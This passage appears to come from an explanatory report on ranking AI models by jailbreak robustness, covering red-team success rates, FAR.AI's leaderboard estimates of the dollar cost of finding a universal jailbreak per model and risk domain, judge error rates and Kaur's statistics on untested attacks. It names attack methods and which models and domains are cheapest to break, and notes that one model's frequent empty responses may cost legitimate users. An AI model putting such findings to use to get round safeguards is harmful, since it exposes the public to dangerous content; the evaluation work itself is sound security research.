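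The order of Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 also depends on how many of the five judges must agree. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 4.8 when at least three had to agree, but better when one or two votes were enough. Fable 5 did best at every threshold. Fable 5.1 also faced a newer attacker model in the second round. A stronger attacker could explain some of Fable 5.1's higher rates, and nobody has rerun the older models against the newer attacker.

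Fable 5 returned an empty response to 44% of attempts in these two families, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8 and 24% for Fable 5.1. Among answered attempts, tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1, so Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 under tree search comes mostly from answering less often. An attacker gains nothing from an empty response, so the overall rates are still the right ones for a security ranking, but some of that protection may make the model less useful to legitimate users. Empty responses don't explain Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 under persuasion, which succeeded on 3.1% of answered attempts on Opus 4.8, 0.7% on Fable 5 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1.

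The weakest model also varied with the attacker's goal. On exploit development, attacks had a 21.9% success rate against Opus 4.8 and never succeeded against either Fable model. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%, and Fable 5, the most robust overall, was weakest on misinformation, at 21.7%. An attacker who can choose the model as well as the attack could use a different model for each goal. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI argues that attackers refused by one model will probably try others, so the security of the ecosystem depends greatly on the weakest model they can reach. A ranking helps a company decide which model to deploy, but attackers can still use other models.

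### Objections to worst-case rankings

Worst-case ranking makes most sense when attackers are skilled and a single success could do great harm. Its most obvious weakness is that the result depends on the strongest attack the testers included. Cisco compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 models. Attack success rates for Gemini 3 Pro and one version of Grok 4.1 Fast were more than 54 percentage points higher in multi-turn conversations, while the rates for three Amazon Nova models were lower. Leaving out multi-turn attacks would have lowered the worst-case rates of the first two models by more than 54 points and left those of the Nova models unchanged.

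The measured worst case is also noisy and tends to be too high. Suppose ten attacks each have a true success rate of 20%, and a tester measures each on a separate sample of 100 requests. The standard error of each rate is 4 points, and the largest of the ten will be about 26% on average. The mean of the ten is unbiased, and its standard error is only 1.3 points. Testers can remove the bias in the worst case by using half of the requests to find the strongest attack and the other half to measure its success rate.

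If testers keep going until something works, every model may fail. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the UK AI Security Institute broke every system it tested, so ranking those systems by whether a jailbreak exists would put them all level. The time needed to break them still differed, so they can be ranked by effort instead. For some models, that time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months.

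### The cost of finding a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched at the end of July 2026, measures effort in dollars. Timm and colleagues added 500 combinations by an experienced red-teamer to their 1,000 random ones, all built from the same 67 techniques. They tried each combination on eight requests in each of five risk domains. If it succeeded on at least half of a domain's eight requests, they tried it on 24 new ones from that domain. If it again succeeded on at least half, they tried it on the domain's full set of 72 and applied the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak to that set.

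The simplest cost estimate divides the money spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This gives $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and ten variants of one idea are less useful to a searcher than ten different ideas. Timm and colleagues therefore also calculate

cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N/W) × R.

Here c is the average price of one attempt, and s is the average chance that a combination passes a first screen of eight requests. The attacker tests those that pass on 95 more requests, which is enough to confirm whether they are universal. N is the number of combinations, W is the expected number that pass both steps, and R is a correction for near-duplicates, which is 1 if all successful combinations are distinct. Suppose an attempt costs one cent, 5% of combinations pass the screen, one in 100 passes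 both steps and R is 1. Each combination then takes an average of 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts, so the cost is $0.01 × 12.75 × 100, or $12.75.

When the search found no universal jailbreak, W would be close to zero and the cost would be infinite. Timm and colleagues instead set W to 3, roughly the highest expected number compatible with finding none at 95% confidence, which gives a lower bound on the cost.

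| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are tied because the same lower bound applies to both. In biology, all four are tied. The bound is for an average search, so a lucky attacker could spend less.

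The order of the models didn't change when Timm and colleagues varied the size of the screen, the 75% threshold and the other settings. The order of the domains is less stable. In its launch statement, FAR.AI says breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain costs $24 and calls cyber the model's weakest domain. The $24 is probably the simple average, since the fuller formula gives $206, the highest cost among the four domains in which Grok 4.5 failed.

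The gap between the two weaker models is smaller when the attacker is skilled. Of the red-teamer's 500 combinations, 385 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, a ratio of 1.7, compared with 3.5 in the random search. None was universal against the other two models. F5's *Capability is closing the open-closed gap* (2026), a security vendor's index from August, also puts Claude Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, which gives some support to both ends of the ranking.

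### Judge errors and limits of the leaderboard

Five members of FAR.AI's red team checked the automatic judge by labelling 600 responses and then reviewing every case where the judge disagreed with them. The table gives the judge's final error rates.

| Model | Failed attacks counted as successes | Successful attacks missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.6% (4 of 87) | 24.7% (21 of 85) |
| Grok 4.3 | 3.0% (2 of 67) | 23.0% (37 of 161) |
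| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% (2 of 100) | No successes in the sample |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% (0 of 100) | No successes in the sample |

Only Gemini 3.1 Pro is among the four ranked models. Timm and colleagues argue that the judge's errors don't affect the comparison between models, and the similar figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 support this for the bottom of the ranking. The rate of missed successes is unknown for the models at the top, and even for older models from the same developers.

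A combination has to score 75% to count as a universal jailbreak, so missed successes matter. If the judge missed 24.7% of successes at random, a combination that worked on every request would score 75.3% and barely qualify. In biology, where the judge missed 33%, it would score 67% and fail. The miss rate must be lower for some combinations, since the same judge identified ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3. The judge could still overlook universal jailbreaks, but its false positive rate is below 5%, which could hardly lift a useless combination to 75%. The evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are easy to break is therefore stronger than the evidence that the other two are hard to break.

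The leaderboard also leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because running them across so many combinations and requests would cost too much. In Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, says explicitly that this is deliberately not the hardest possible test. The omission matters particularly for Claude Fable 5, because in the red-team study fixed templates almost never worked on it, but tree search succeeded on 5% of requests. The two results are compatible, since an attack can succeed that often without being close to universal, but the leaderboard's lower bound doesn't apply to an attacker who adapts.

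The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would cost. Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate. They think the differences between models are too large for this to change the comparison, which is plausible for the two tiers but less certain for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

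### From tested to untested attacks

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test with no failures should change our beliefs. Suppose a model produces harmful answers at either a higher rate p₁ or a lower rate p₀. The likelihood ratio for n independent prompts without a failure is

[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ.

With 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench in Kaur's calculation, and rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073. A clean result is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, so it is strong evidence for that rate over the higher one. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, so a clean result barely distinguishes the two. A benchmark of this size can therefore support claims about common failures but not rare ones.

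By the same reasoning, a high success rate doesn't by itself make an attack a good test. Suppose an adaptive campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead broke 85% of acceptable models, the same failure would reduce the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Kaur also warns that a campaign of a hundred prompts, each based on the last response, counts as one trial, not a hundred.

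These calculations apply only to prompts like those in the test. A model might fail on just one kind of prompt, which real attackers almost always use but the test almost never includes. Attackers would nearly always succeed, even though the test found no failures. As Kaur points out, a test that finds no failures puts no upper limit on harm in deployment without some assumption linking the test prompts to those used in deployment.

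One possible assumption is that the tested attack families are a random sample of those that attackers will use. If a model resists all k of them, the 95% upper limit on the share of families that would break it is

1 − 0.05^(1/k).

The limit is 63% for three families and 14% for twenty. Adding thousands of prompts doesn't lower it, because the sample size is the number of families. The assumption is also optimistic, because testers tend to choose well-known attacks, developers train against those attacks, and attackers look for new ones when the old ones stop working.

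New attacks can also change the worst-case results of the most robust models more than those of the least robust. If the models don't change, an extra attack can only raise a model's union success rate or lower the cost of breaking it. Grok 4.5 would remain cheap to break, but a single new attack could make Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol just as cheap.

Kaur recommends that testers report success rates for held-out attack families, to show how much worse a model does against new attacks. For a ranking, testers would also need to check whether the models keep the same order against the held-out families. A new attack could have a success rate 30 points higher against every model and leave the ranking unchanged, or a higher rate against only one model and change the order.
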